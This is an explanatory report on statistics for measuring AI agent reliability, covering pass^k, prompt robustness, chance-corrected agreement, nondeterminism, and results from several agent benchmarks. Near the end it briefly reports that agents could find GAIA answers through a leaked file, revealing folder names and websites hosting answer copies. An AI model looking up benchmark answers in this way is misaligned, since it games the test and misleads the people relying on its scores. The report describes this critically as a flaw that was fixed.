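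To estimate them from n runs with c successes, the researchers look at every possible group of k runs. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs from n:

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

If an agent passes three of five runs, both runs pass in three of the ten possible pairs, so pass^2 is 0.30. At least one run passes in nine of the pairs, so pass@2 is 0.90.

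One shortcut is to raise the observed success rate to the power k, which here gives 0.6² = 0.36. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses this method with five runs per task. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that the shortcut is biased upward for the same reason as outcome consistency. For an agent with a true success rate of 50%, pass^5 is 3.1%, but the shortcut gives 11% on average with five runs. The unbiased estimate needs at least k runs. With exactly k runs, it can only be 0 or 1 on each task, so the average is informative only over many tasks.

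Milletarì and Kundu also stress that researchers should calculate pass^k for each task before averaging. Agent A, which always solves the same 80 tasks out of 100, has a pass^5 of 80%. Raising its overall success rate to the fifth power would give 33%, agent B's score. Anthropic's figure of 42% for three runs at a 75% success rate likewise holds only if the agent has a 75% success rate on every task.

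In the original 2024 tests, GPT-4o fell between agents A and B. It solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8 was about 25%. Yao and colleagues rightly present this as a steep decline. If GPT-4o had had a 61% chance of solving each task, though, its pass^8 would have been only about 2%, so it must have solved a sizeable minority of tasks almost every time.

The choice of measure can also determine whether an improvement is visible. Milletarì and Kundu compared agents built on Qwen-3.8-27b before and after reinforcement learning, using about 500 tasks from five business settings. Training raised the average success rate by 4 to 15 percentage points in all five settings. At pass@5 the overall difference was no longer statistically clear, and at pass@20 the two agents were almost indistinguishable. Training apparently made the agent succeed more often on tasks it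 could already solve occasionally. A company that needs the agent to work the first time would value that gain, but would not see it in the pass@20 results.

### The prompt robustness ratio

To test the effect of rewording, Rabanser and colleagues generate five paraphrases of each task and compare two overall accuracies:

prompt robustness = accuracy on reworded prompts ÷ accuracy on original prompts, capped at 1

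The score can be calculated by dividing an agent's accuracy on reworded tasks by its accuracy on the original tasks. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.75. The ratio is easy to interpret as the share of accuracy that remains after rewording, but newly solved tasks can offset newly failed ones. If an agent solved 50 of 100 original tasks, then failed those 50 and solved the other 50 after rewording, its score would still be 1.

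A smaller problem is that the cap can make an agent look slightly sensitive to wording when it isn't. Suppose an agent has 50% accuracy regardless of wording, but by chance it scores 55% on one set of rewordings and 45% on another. The uncapped ratios are 1.10 and 0.90, which average 1. The cap lowers the first ratio to 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so the average drops to 0.95.

Faghih and colleagues recommend reporting three kinds of accuracy instead. Strict accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly under every wording, and expected accuracy is the average across wordings. The third is the share it answers correctly under at least one wording. These correspond to pass^k, ordinary accuracy and pass@k, with wordings in place of runs. In the example of the agent whose result changes on every task, they would be 0%, 50% and 100%, which makes the instability obvious.

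For classification, *What Did I Do Wrong?* (2024) also scores answers item by item. It defines sensitivity as how much the prediction for one item changes across versions of a prompt, and uses "consistency" for a separate comparison between items of the same class. A prompt could therefore have both low sensitivity and low consistency if it reliably puts one item in the right class and another item of that class in the wrong one.

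### Correcting for agreement by chance

Agreement between an agent's answers is sometimes weak evidence of consistency, because unrelated answers would agree nearly as often. If an agent approves 90% of refund requests at random, two of its answers will both be "yes" 81% of the time and both "no" 1% of the time, so they will agree 82% of the time. The agent would seem fairly consistent even though it ignored the requests.

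Kappa corrects for this by measuring how far agreement exceeds the chance level, as a share of the most it could:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

At 82% agreement, the refund agent's kappa is 0. If it agreed with itself 91% of the time, kappa would be 0.50.

Correcting for chance made a large difference in *RubricAtlas* (2026), a study in which two model judges graded 989 reports by research agents. On the main criteria, the judges agreed on 85.4% of decisions and kappa was 0.71. On a set of negative criteria that rarely applied, they agreed on 99.0%, but kappa was only 0.39. One judge applied these criteria 262 times in 25,164 decisions, and the other 151 times. At those rates, two judges choosing at random would agree about 98.4% of the time, so even perfect agreement would have exceeded chance by only about 1.6 percentage points.

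Outcome consistency also includes a crude correction for chance. It equals kappa with chance agreement set to 0.5, which simplifies to 2 × agreement − 1. But two runs of an agent with an 80% success rate would agree on 68% of tasks by chance, not 50%. With 68% as the chance level, agent A has a kappa of 1 and agent B has a kappa of 0. Agent B's outcome consistency of 0.36 therefore reflects its accuracy, since its runs are no more likely than chance to succeed on the same tasks.

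Kappa isn't always better to report than raw agreement. If an agent answers "yes" to everything, chance agreement is 100% and kappa is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero. When questions have many possible answers, such as the names of television networks, chance agreement is usually low and correcting for it changes little. The correction matters most for yes-or-no decisions and pass rates near 0% or 100%. In those cases, raw agreement measures how often two answers match, and kappa indicates how much of that agreement depends on the particular case.

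### Does strict scoring exaggerate the effect of wording?

If a scoring rule rejects correct answers in an unexpected form, a new prompt can lower a model's score without making its answers worse. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this explains much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies. They tested seven models without tools on six benchmarks, each with 12 prompt templates that varied the wording of the instructions, the option labels and the way an answer was requested. The models always chose the most probable next piece of text, which removed the randomness of sampling.

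The researchers scored most of the results in two ways. The conventional method for multiple-choice questions compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the options. The alternative method used a model to judge whether the written answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of the small model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across prompt templates under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. The standard deviation was 0.5 points when a model judged the answers.

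Model rankings became steadier too. Hua and colleagues measured the correlation between rankings from different templates, where 1 means identical order. For the same four open models, the average correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.92. Rule-based scoring also did well when the rules were good enough. On a set of mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave a correlation of 0.96, the same as the judge.

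These results are strong evidence against crude answer matching. They are less convincing as evidence that wording hardly matters, because the standard deviation of overall accuracy, like the robustness ratio, can miss changes on individual questions that cancel out. In another part of the study, human annotators graded one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. The model was right under some templates and wrong under others on 27% of the questions, and on 48% of those from GPQA, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions.

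Hua and colleagues interpret these figures as stability. Agreement across all 12 templates is a demanding standard, since one odd result breaks it, and kappa for the combined results was 0.81. Even so, average agreement doesn't help a user who asks only one of these questions. The grading also recorded only whether each answer was right or wrong, so the share of questions with the same answer every time may well be lower than 73%.

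A lenient judge could also make a model look more stable than it is. Suppose the correct answer is "Showtime", and the model answers "Showtime" under one template and "Showtime or HBO" under another. If the judge accepts both, accuracy stays the same even though the second answer doesn't tell the user which network is correct. If the judge accepted every answer, measured prompt sensitivity would be zero.

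The judge's leniency probably doesn't explain the main results of Hua and colleagues. Its decisions closely matched the human annotators' majority view, and replacing the judge with a model from another company made little difference on ARC-Challenge. But those questions had short reference answers. Agents often write long reports, which give a judge more discretion. In *RubricAtlas*, the stricter of the two judges scored reports 8 points lower on average, although both ranked the agents in much the same order.

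Judges can also be sensitive to wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), researchers gave two judges the same ten questions with two equivalent sets of instructions, running each version 20 times. On several questions, the majority verdict changed with the instructions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* covers the same problem on a larger scale, with 825 test conditions across 12 datasets and six families of judges. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) provides a benchmark for it. Researchers who use a judge to measure rewording consistency should therefore keep the judge's instructions fixed while they reword the agent's prompts. They can check for leniency by giving the judge pairs of answers known to differ, such as "Showtime" and "AMC", and counting how many it marks as matching.

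## How much of the disagreement comes from the wording and how much from chance?

An agent whose results vary from run to run can look sensitive to wording even when it isn't, so a tester needs to know how often the results differ when the prompt stays the same.

### Why identical prompts give different answers

Setting the temperature to zero removes sampling, the main cause of variation between runs, but a model's answers can still vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains how rounding causes this.

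Computers store the numbers inside a model with a limited number of significant digits, so adding them in a different order can give a different total. With three digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,230. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240.

The order of the additions depends on how many users' requests the server processes together. Each core of a graphics processor can handle a complete sum when the server is busy, but several cores may split a sum when it is quiet. The same prompt can therefore go through slightly different arithmetic each time. If two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer follows from that choice. A common explanation is that the order varies because the cores finish at unpredictable times, but Thinking Machines Lab repeated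 a large matrix multiplication 1,000 times and got exactly the same numbers every time.

Testers who run a model on their own hardware can avoid this with software that adds numbers in the same order at any load. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes such an option for SGLang, an open-source program for running models. The option slows the program somewhat. A user in an OpenAI forum thread also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* relays one test on a similar program, where this approach lengthened a job from 26 seconds to 42.

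Agents have further sources of variation, because search engines update their results, websites change and tools sometimes fail.

| Cause of variation | Can a tester freeze it? |
|---|---|
| Sampling | Yes, if the service lets users set the temperature |
| Rounding that depends on server load | Usually only on the tester's own hardware |
| Model updates | Often, by requesting a fixed version instead of the latest one |
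| Search results and web pages | Yes, with a stored collection of pages and a fixed search program |
| Tool failures and delays | Mostly, with simulated tools |

A reworded prompt may lead the agent to send a search query that nobody recorded, so replaying recorded results isn't enough. If testers can't keep part of the environment fixed, they can at least run the wordings in random order, so that a change partway through the test affects all the wordings about equally.

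Freezing everything can also mislead. A fully frozen agent gives one answer per wording, so its success rate on a task under each wording is either 0% or 100%. Suppose that with sampling on, an agent succeeds 52% of the time under one wording and 48% under another. When frozen, it might always succeed under the first and always fail under the second, which would greatly exaggerate the difference users experience. A test meant to predict everyday use should keep the usual sampling settings and measure how much the results vary by chance.

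### Several wordings, several runs of each

To measure both causes, testers write several wordings of each task and run each wording several times. Suppose an agent attempts one task under three wordings, with enough runs to establish its true success rates:

| Wording | Success rate p | Variance within the wording, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.21 |
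| Average | 0.7 | 0.13 |

Across all runs, the success rate is 0.7, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Chance within a wording accounts for 0.13 of this. The rest is the variance between the wordings, which is the average squared distance of their success rates from 0.7:

(0.2² + 0.2² + 0.4²) ÷ 3 = 0.08

About 62% of the variance is therefore chance and 38% comes from the wording.

Pairwise agreement gives a similar result. Two runs on the same wording agree, meaning both pass or both fail, 82% of the time for A, 82% for B and 58% for C, an average of 74%. Two runs on different wordings agree 82% of the time for A and B but only 34% of the time when C is paired with either of them (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7), an average of 50% across the three pairs.

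Runs on different wordings disagree 50% of the time, but runs on the same wording disagree 26% of the time, so changing the wording adds only 24 percentage points. A tester who ran each wording once would see only the 50% and might attribute all of the disagreement to the wording.

Chance can also make success rates appear to differ between wordings when they don't. If all three wordings had a success rate of 0.7, the rates observed in five runs of each would have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, so three successes under one wording and five under another would not be unusual. To correct for this, researchers can subtract the variance due to chance from the variance of the observed rates. The variance due to chance is the average variance within a wording divided by the number of runs per wording. Comparing how often pairs of runs agree within and across wordings avoids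 the problem, as long as no run is paired with itself. This comparison also works for free-text answers, and Raj and colleagues use a related one for trajectories.

### Labels held steady while the format broke

In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury (2026) tested eight open models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, without tools, using both paraphrased prompts and repeated runs. Each model sorted 4,000 short news items into World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech. It had to answer in JSON, a structured text format that programs can read, and include a supporting passage and three key phrases copied from the item. Each model ran a base prompt and three paraphrases of it three times each, at a low temperature of 0.2.

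The researchers scored the label separately from the format, and recovered labels from broken JSON where they could. The results for Qwen2.5-7B show why this matters:

| Prompt | Outputs with readable JSON | Same label as under the base prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 98.6% | – |
| Paraphrase 1 | 31.2% | 94.1% |
| Paraphrase 2 | 97.9% | 95.4% |
| Paraphrase 3 | 30.9% | 95.3% |

Chance can't explain the drop in readable JSON, because all three runs of the base prompt produced readable JSON for 98.4% of the items. An agent that passed these outputs to another program would have failed on most items under two of the paraphrases, even though the model nearly always chose the same category.

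The paraphrases may not be equivalent. The base prompt and paraphrase 2 ask for the key phrases as a "list", while paraphrases 1 and 3 only say that the field must contain three of them. Qwen's output broke down under the two prompts that omit the word "list". In the failed output that Maiti and Chowdhury show, it wrote the phrases one after another instead of as a list. The missing word probably explains much of Qwen's result, but it doesn't explain that of Llama-3-8B, which produced readable JSON only 15% of the time under paraphrase 1 and 28% under paraphrase 2, but 96% under paraphrase 3. Mistral-7B stayed between 96% and 98% under all four prompts.

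The effect on labels is harder to separate from chance. All three runs of Qwen's base prompt gave the same label for 97.7% of items. The paraphrase figures compare only two outputs at a time, and two outputs agree at least as often as three. Two runs of the base prompt must therefore agree on at least 97.7% of items, and changing the wording added between 2 and 6 points of disagreement. For Llama-3, two of the paraphrases matched the base prompt's labels 92% and 94% of the time, while all three base runs agreed only 88% of the time. The 88% again requires three outputs to agree, so these figures don't show whether those two paraphrases had any effect.

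The study also reports how often two outputs both followed every rule, but these figures can't be right as defined. Mistral's figure is about 70%, but only about 43% of its outputs under any prompt followed every rule.

### What a reliability of 0.65 means

In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) studied variation between prompts without chance variation between runs. They gave 15 open models, again without tools, 2,365 school science questions under 32 prompt configurations. These combined four wordings of the instructions, four orders of the answer options, and either zero or two solved examples. They took the most probable option letter as the model's answer, so repeating a configuration always gave the same result.

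They analysed the results with generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that divides the variation in scores among its sources. In an exam, these might be the student, the question and the examiner. Li and Ni measured how difficult each question was for a given model, and treated the configurations as repeated measurements of that difficulty:

reliability = variance in difficulty between questions ÷ (that variance + variance due to the configuration)

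With a single configuration, this reliability was at most 0.65 for every model. This means that when a researcher uses one prompt to find out which questions a model gets wrong, at most 65% of the variation between questions reflects lasting differences in difficulty, and the rest is specific to that prompt. The figure is not a measure of accuracy or the probability that an agent will do its job.

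Qwen2.5-7B had a reliability of 0.65 and an average accuracy of 96.2%, and its accuracy varied by only 1.1 percentage points across the 32 configurations. These figures imply that two configurations would give the same result, right or wrong, on about 97% of questions, compared with about 93% by chance at this accuracy. Although the model's overall accuracy was stable, it would correctly answer about a third of the questions it missed under one configuration when tested under another.

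Averaging over more configurations quickly raises reliability. If r is the reliability with one configuration, the reliability with K configurations is Kr ÷ (1 + (K − 1)r). A reliability of 0.65 with one configuration rises to 0.88 with four and 0.98 with all 32.

The 0.65 doesn't measure the effect of wording alone, because it also reflects changes in the order of the options and the number of solved examples. Li and Ni separated these effects for overall accuracy and found that the largest one depended on the model. Wording explained 71% of the variance between configurations for Qwen2-0.5B, but only 19% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the number of examples explained 73%.

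Adding solved examples changes more than the prompt's wording, and it lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 88.5% to 67.7%. Li and Ni recommend reporting such settings separately and averaging only over interchangeable choices, such as equivalent wordings. For agents, the same rule would mean reporting results separately for each set of tools.

### A test that one disagreement settles

Raj and colleagues propose a significance test for consistency. Its starting hypothesis is perfect consistency, which means that any two outputs for the same task are certain to agree. The test uses the statistic:

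T = √M × (average agreement − 1) ÷ s

where M is the number of tasks and s is the standard deviation of agreement across tasks. At the usual 5% level, a value below −1.645 rejects the hypothesis.

If the hypothesis of perfect consistency were true, every pair would agree, so average agreement would be 1, s would be 0, and T would be zero divided by zero. The normal distribution that Raj and colleagues use for T therefore can't apply. No test is needed, because a single genuine disagreement proves that consistency isn't perfect.

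The test can even miss such a disagreement. Suppose an agent is fully consistent on 99 tasks and inconsistent on one. T is then exactly −1, however severe the inconsistency, so the test doesn't reject a hypothesis that the data refutes. If three of the 100 tasks are equally inconsistent, T is −1.75 and the test rejects the hypothesis.

Rejecting the null hypothesis is also uninformative, because almost any agent that uses sampling will sometimes disagree with itself. In the experiment with repeated paraphrasing, Raj and colleagues found statistically significant inconsistency in every case, but three equally inconsistent tasks out of the 50 would have been enough to produce that result.

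The test also cannot show that the wording caused the disagreement, because it assumes that all wordings of a task produce the same distribution of answers and so pools the effect of wording with chance. In the same experiment, the researchers compared each reworded run with the majority result of 12 runs on the original prompt. This gives a steady reference point but hides how much the agent's results normally vary on the same prompt. If the agent passed 7 of the 12 original runs, the reference result would be a pass, and another run on the unchanged prompt would disagree with it about 42% of the time.

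### Estimating the size of the effect

An estimate of how much the wording matters, with a confidence interval, is more useful than a significance test alone, which doesn't show the size of the effect. For each task, testers can subtract the agreement between runs on different wordings from the agreement between runs on the same wording. Suppose the difference averages 10 percentage points over 100 tasks, with a standard deviation of 32 points. The standard error is 32 ÷ √100 = 3.2 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 4 to 16 points. A company can compare that range with the largest effect it would tolerate.

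The calculation has to count tasks rather than runs, because runs on the same task share its difficulty. If each of the 100 tasks had three wordings and three runs per wording, the 900 runs would not be 900 independent pieces of evidence.

Raj and colleagues give a similar interval for average agreement in their appendix, but it fails when no runs disagree, because its width is then zero. A common rule of thumb for that case is to divide 3 by the number of tasks, which gives a rough upper limit on the share of similar tasks that could show disagreement. If a test of 50 tasks finds no disagreement, up to about 6% of similar tasks could still show some in the same test.

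### Choosing tasks, wordings and runs

For a fixed total number of runs, Raj and colleagues suggest using about as many tasks as runs per task, such as 30 tasks with 30 runs each for a total of 900. But their formula for tasks that differ in consistency supports using more tasks, because part of the error comes from differences between tasks, and extra runs on the same tasks don't reduce it.

The smallest design that can separate the effect of wording from chance has two wordings and two runs of each. The next table compares three ways to divide 900 runs. It assumes that the true effect of wording has a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, and that chance adds as much noise as it would for an agent that succeeds in half its attempts under every wording.

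| Tasks | Wordings per task | Runs per wording | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 225 | 2 | 2 | ± 7 points |
| 100 | 3 | 3 | ± 6 points |
| 30 | 5 | 6 | ± 10 points |

The exact margins depend on the assumptions, but 30 tasks are too few here however often the agent repeats them. The margins also leave out an advantage of the 100-task design over the 225-task one, which uses only two wordings and so can easily miss the phrasing that causes trouble. If a tester had picked two of the three wordings in the earlier example at random, there would have been a one-in-three chance of getting A and B, which have identical success rates. However, extra wordings take more work than extra runs if people have to check that each one preserves the question.

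More runs per task help developers identify which tasks are fragile. Even with ten runs of one wording, the estimated success rate has a standard error of about 14 percentage points if the true rate is 0.7. Developers can test many tasks with a few runs each, then run the ones whose results changed more times. They should base their estimates for those tasks on the new runs only, because tasks chosen for their inconsistent results will, on average, look more fragile in the original runs than they are.

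## How consistent are current models and agents when prompts change slightly?

The most complete figures for agents come from a Princeton University study by Rabanser and colleagues, which tested agents across repeated runs and reworded prompts. On average, the agents kept about 86% of their accuracy when given paraphrased prompts, with losses ranging from 4% to 24% of an agent's accuracy. Other tests give figures well outside this range, partly because they measure different things.

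### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

The final version of the study, which Rabanser and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models range from early 2024 releases, such as Claude 3 Haiku, to 2026 releases, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

Each model worked as an agent on two benchmarks, GAIA and the simulated customer-service test τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and its grader accepts only an exact match with the reference answer. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24.

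The study's protocol specifies five runs of each task and five paraphrases written by GPT-4o. The researchers set the temperature to zero, except for reasoning models, which don't let users change it. In further runs, they injected faults such as login and tool-call errors with a probability of 0.2, or changed the names and data formats that the tools used.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* is a public dashboard with the current scores. On 25 November 2026, outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87 across the 15 agents, with a median of 0.70. Prompt robustness ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, with a median of 0.87.

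Each of these scores is an average across the two benchmarks, and an agent can do much better on one than the other. The next table gives the results for each benchmark separately for three agents. The GAIA figures come from Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, as of 14 June 2026. The τ-bench figures come from three other dashboard pages, *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

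| Agent | Benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Prompt robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.829 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.2 | GAIA | 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.2 | τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.795 | 0.872 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | GAIA | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.761 | 1.000 |

The τ-bench scores are based on very little data. The protocol specifies five runs per task, but these accuracies are consistent with three. They correspond to 62, 47 and 16 successes out of 78 runs (26 × 3), and no whole number of successes out of 130 (26 × 5) would produce any of them. With three runs per task, GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five tasks and GPT-5.2 on six, so the difference between their scores of 0.829 and 0.795 comes from one task. GPT-5.2's prompt robustness of 0.872 comes from 41 successes with reworded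 prompts and 47 with the originals, a difference too small to rule out chance.

GAIA has over six times as many tasks, so its scores are steadier. GPT-5.5 was nearly twice as accurate as GPT-5.2 there and lost much less of its accuracy when prompts were reworded, but its outcome consistency was almost the same. After correction for the small number of runs, GPT-5.5's consistency score of 0.60 means that if it attempted the same GAIA question twice, one run would pass and the other fail 25% of the time, assuming the score came from five runs per question, or 30% assuming three.

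Claude 3 Haiku has the highest outcome consistency of the three on GAIA, but it solved only 13% of the questions. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models often match or exceed larger ones in consistency, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. For Haiku, low accuracy explains most of the result. If an agent had a 13% chance of solving every question, two runs would have the same outcome 78% of the time, because both would usually fail. At GPT-5.5's accuracy, they would have the same outcome 53% of the time. Correcting for chance agreement (kappa) reduces Haiku's lead from 0.24 to about 0.1. Temperature may account for some of the remaining lead, since the researchers could set it to zero for Haiku but not for reasoning models.

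Prompt robustness has the opposite bias, because a ratio makes small losses by weak agents look large. Rewording lowered Haiku's accuracy on GAIA from 12.9% to about 8.5%, a loss of roughly four percentage points, which gives a ratio of 0.66. GPT-5.5 lost nearly six points, from 62.8% to about 57%, but its ratio is 0.91. The loss in points is the better measure of how many more requests will fail.

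On GAIA, consistency usually rose or fell steadily from the easiest level to the hardest, depending on the agent. It was not usually lowest on tasks of medium difficulty, where results should be most mixed because an agent is likely to pass about half the time. Prompt robustness had no clear relation to difficulty.

The agents' actions and resource use also varied between identical runs. All 15 agents were more consistent in which types of action they took than in the order they took them. For GPT-5.5 on GAIA, the two scores were 0.71 and 0.53. Rabanser and colleagues see this as a sign of unstable planning, but part of the gap comes from how the scores are defined, since two runs with the same sequence of actions must also have the same mix of actions, but not vice versa. GPT-5.5's resource consistency of 0.61 on GAIA means that measures such as cost and running time typically had a standard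 deviation of about half their average.

### Broken tools and reworded prompts

Rewording prompts hurt agents' performance more than technical faults did. On the dashboard, fault robustness averages 0.97 and prompt robustness 0.86, and all 15 agents score lower on rewordings than on faults. Changes to the tools' formats also did little harm, with an average score of 0.95. Princeton University's *Key Findings* page describes this pattern as counterintuitive, since a broken tool seems a more serious obstacle than a new phrasing.

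A likely reason is that a failed tool call returns an error, so the agent can detect the fault and try again. If each call fails independently with probability 0.2, two attempts both fail 4% of the time, and three all fail 0.8% of the time. A reworded prompt produces no error message, so an agent that misreads it has no reason to reconsider.

The comparison between tool faults and paraphrases also depends on how severe each is, and there is no common scale for measuring them. If the researchers had made the tools fail 60% of the time, or disabled one tool for a whole run, faults might have done more damage than paraphrases. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only some of the changes that agents meet in practice. Even at the severity they chose, GPT-5.2 was an exception on GAIA, where it was less robust to faults (0.62) than to prompt changes (0.73).

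Faulty paraphrases could also account for part of the loss. If GPT-4o changed the task in 5% of its paraphrases, an agent unaffected by wording would still lose about 5% of its accuracy. The researchers used only one scaffold, or harness, for each benchmark, and warn that others could produce quite different results. They plan to test widely used ones such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex.

### Rewordings and faults together

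ReliabilityBench (January 2026) combines repeated runs, changes in task wording and tool faults in a single design. Its tasks cover scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. One setting controls how much the task description changes while the required end state stays the same, and another controls how badly the tools fail. It tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each as a ReAct agent and as a Reflexion agent, which reviews a failed attempt before trying again. The test included 1,280 runs, an average of 80 for each combination of model, agent type and task area.

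The agents succeeded in 96.9% of runs on unaltered tasks. When the task descriptions were altered at an intensity of 0.2 and the tools still worked, success fell to 88.1%. The agents kept 91% of their accuracy, slightly more than the median Princeton agent. But their failures rose from 3.1% to 11.9% of runs, so someone who has to deal with each failed booking would have nearly four times as many to handle.

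Rate limiting, in which a service temporarily refuses requests because it has received too many, was the most damaging fault. ReAct agents held up better than Reflexion agents under rewordings and faults combined, so Reflexion's extra self-review step didn't make agents more robust here. Neither model is recent, so the results are weak evidence about how robust current agents are. They are more useful as an example of how much a success rate near 100% can depend on undisturbed conditions.

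### Elementary questions, asked repeatedly

Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam tests whether models answer easy questions correctly every time. People might forgive an agent for solving a hard task only some of the time, but would expect it to be consistent on easy ones. LSDI's *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), an Italian news report, gives the test's launch date as 24 November 2026. The test has 544 elementary prompts, some with images, in 136 families of four variants. In an example from Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, the model looks at a neon sign and lists the colour of the third letter of each word. Models take the test without tools, so the results don't apply directly to agents.

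The score is based on pass^4, which is estimated from six runs. There are 15 ways to choose four runs out of six. If a model answers a variant correctly in five of the six runs, only five of those 15 choices exclude the failed run, so the variant contributes 5/15, or one-third of full credit. Four correct runs contribute 1/15, and three or fewer contribute nothing.

This makes the measure very sensitive at high success rates. A model that answers a question correctly 98% of the time has a pass^4 of about 92% on that question.

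Google's announcement contains no scores for individual models. Press reports give OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a score of 92.4%, compared with 100% when one success is enough. If these figures are right, the model answered every question correctly at least once, including those on which it lost points. But one success can easily come from chance when a question has few possible answers. A model guessing at a yes-or-no question would be right at least once in six attempts 98% of the time.

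The score also doesn't strictly measure consistency under rewording, because two variants can have different correct answers. Google describes the variants as slight variations of a task, and the test counts correct answers, not matching ones. For example, a variant of the neon-sign question might ask for the second letter of each word. A model could fail that variant because of the new wording, a harder question or chance. Researchers could separate chance from the other two causes by looking at each variant's six runs. A model that always fails one variant and always passes the other three has a problem with that variant, while occasional failures on all four are ordinary variation between runs.

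### Why the estimates differ

Tests of rewording seem to disagree widely about how much it matters:

| Test | What took the test | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | Gemma-2 without tools, science questions | Standard deviation of accuracy across 12 prompt templates, with a model judge | 0.5 points |
| Rabanser and colleagues | 15 agents | Share of accuracy kept after rewording | 76% to 96% |
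| ReliabilityBench | Four agents | Share of accuracy kept after rewording | 91% |
| Kim and colleagues | Agents in a simulated household | Fall in success rate after rewording | 21% to 52% |

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies measure consistency differently. The standard deviation in the first row and the ratios in the next two rows all use average accuracy, which can hide changes on individual questions. The output consistency of 0.75 to 0.90 that Raj and colleagues report instead compares answers with one another. Converting any of these figures into another would require the results for each question.

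The tests also reword different things. Hua and colleagues mainly varied the instructions around a question. Kim and colleagues changed the names of the objects the agent had to find and turned some commands into questions, which gives an agent many more ways to go wrong. GPT-4o's paraphrases in the Princeton study probably fall between the two.

The effect of paraphrasing depends on the task, even with the same model and the same source of paraphrases. GPT-5.5 lost 9% of its accuracy on GAIA and none on τ-bench. This may be because the agent can ask a simulated customer what they mean on τ-bench, but receives the question only once on GAIA. GAIA's exact-match grading may also contribute, because an agent can find the right fact and still fail if a paraphrase blurs an instruction about how to write the answer. Hua and colleagues raised the same objection to earlier studies of plain models.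 Regrading the same GAIA answers with a model judge could test whether it applies here.

Scaffolds can hide sensitivity to wording as well as cause it. At one point, Princeton's GAIA scaffold lacked a component for reading Excel files, so agents failed every task that included one. Rewording the prompts could not have made those results worse, so the agents would have looked perfectly consistent on those tasks.

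For a team choosing an agent, the most relevant estimate therefore comes from tasks and a scaffold similar to its own. A robustness score of 0.91 on GAIA poorly predicts how the same model will handle reworded refund requests.

### Comparisons over time

Rabanser and colleagues found a small, uneven improvement in reliability. Over 24 months of model releases, their overall reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. According to Princeton's dashboard, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

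The choice of predecessor affects this conclusion. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives it an overall reliability of 0.79 on GAIA, while GPT-5.2 has 0.72. The researchers also tested GPT-5.2 at a "medium" setting, which is presumably the predecessor they meant.

The early preprint, which covered 14 models released over 18 months, had an error in its outcome consistency formula, so its scores can't be compared with those in the final version. For an agent that passed four of five runs, the formula used the sample variance of 0.20, which is slightly larger than the observed variance because it estimates the variance of a wider population. The formula then divided this by 0.16, the largest variance possible at that success rate, and subtracted the result from 1. This gave −0.25, which the program replaced with 0.

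The early score gave zero to every task with mixed results, so it equaled the share of tasks on which all runs had the same outcome. Suppose an agent has unanimous results on 60 tasks and passes four of five runs on each of another 40. The old formula gives it 0.60, and the corrected one gives 0.74. Princeton University credits four readers with reporting the mistake.

The researchers also found that agents could find GAIA's answers. One file in the agent's working directory contained the answer to the task, some folder names revealed which benchmark the agent was taking, and several websites hosted copies of the answers. The final version fixes these problems. An agent that had looked up an answer would have scored well on accuracy, and probably on consistency and prompt robustness too, since the answer stays the same however the question is worded.

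The GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 results on the corrected dashboard are largely comparable because they use the same tasks and formulas. The comparison is weaker if Princeton did not rerun GPT-5.2 after repairing the scaffold. GAIA also uses the live web, so the pages an agent finds can change between tests. Older τ-bench results that cover all 50 airline tasks are not comparable with results on the 26 verified tasks, where accuracy is considerably higher.

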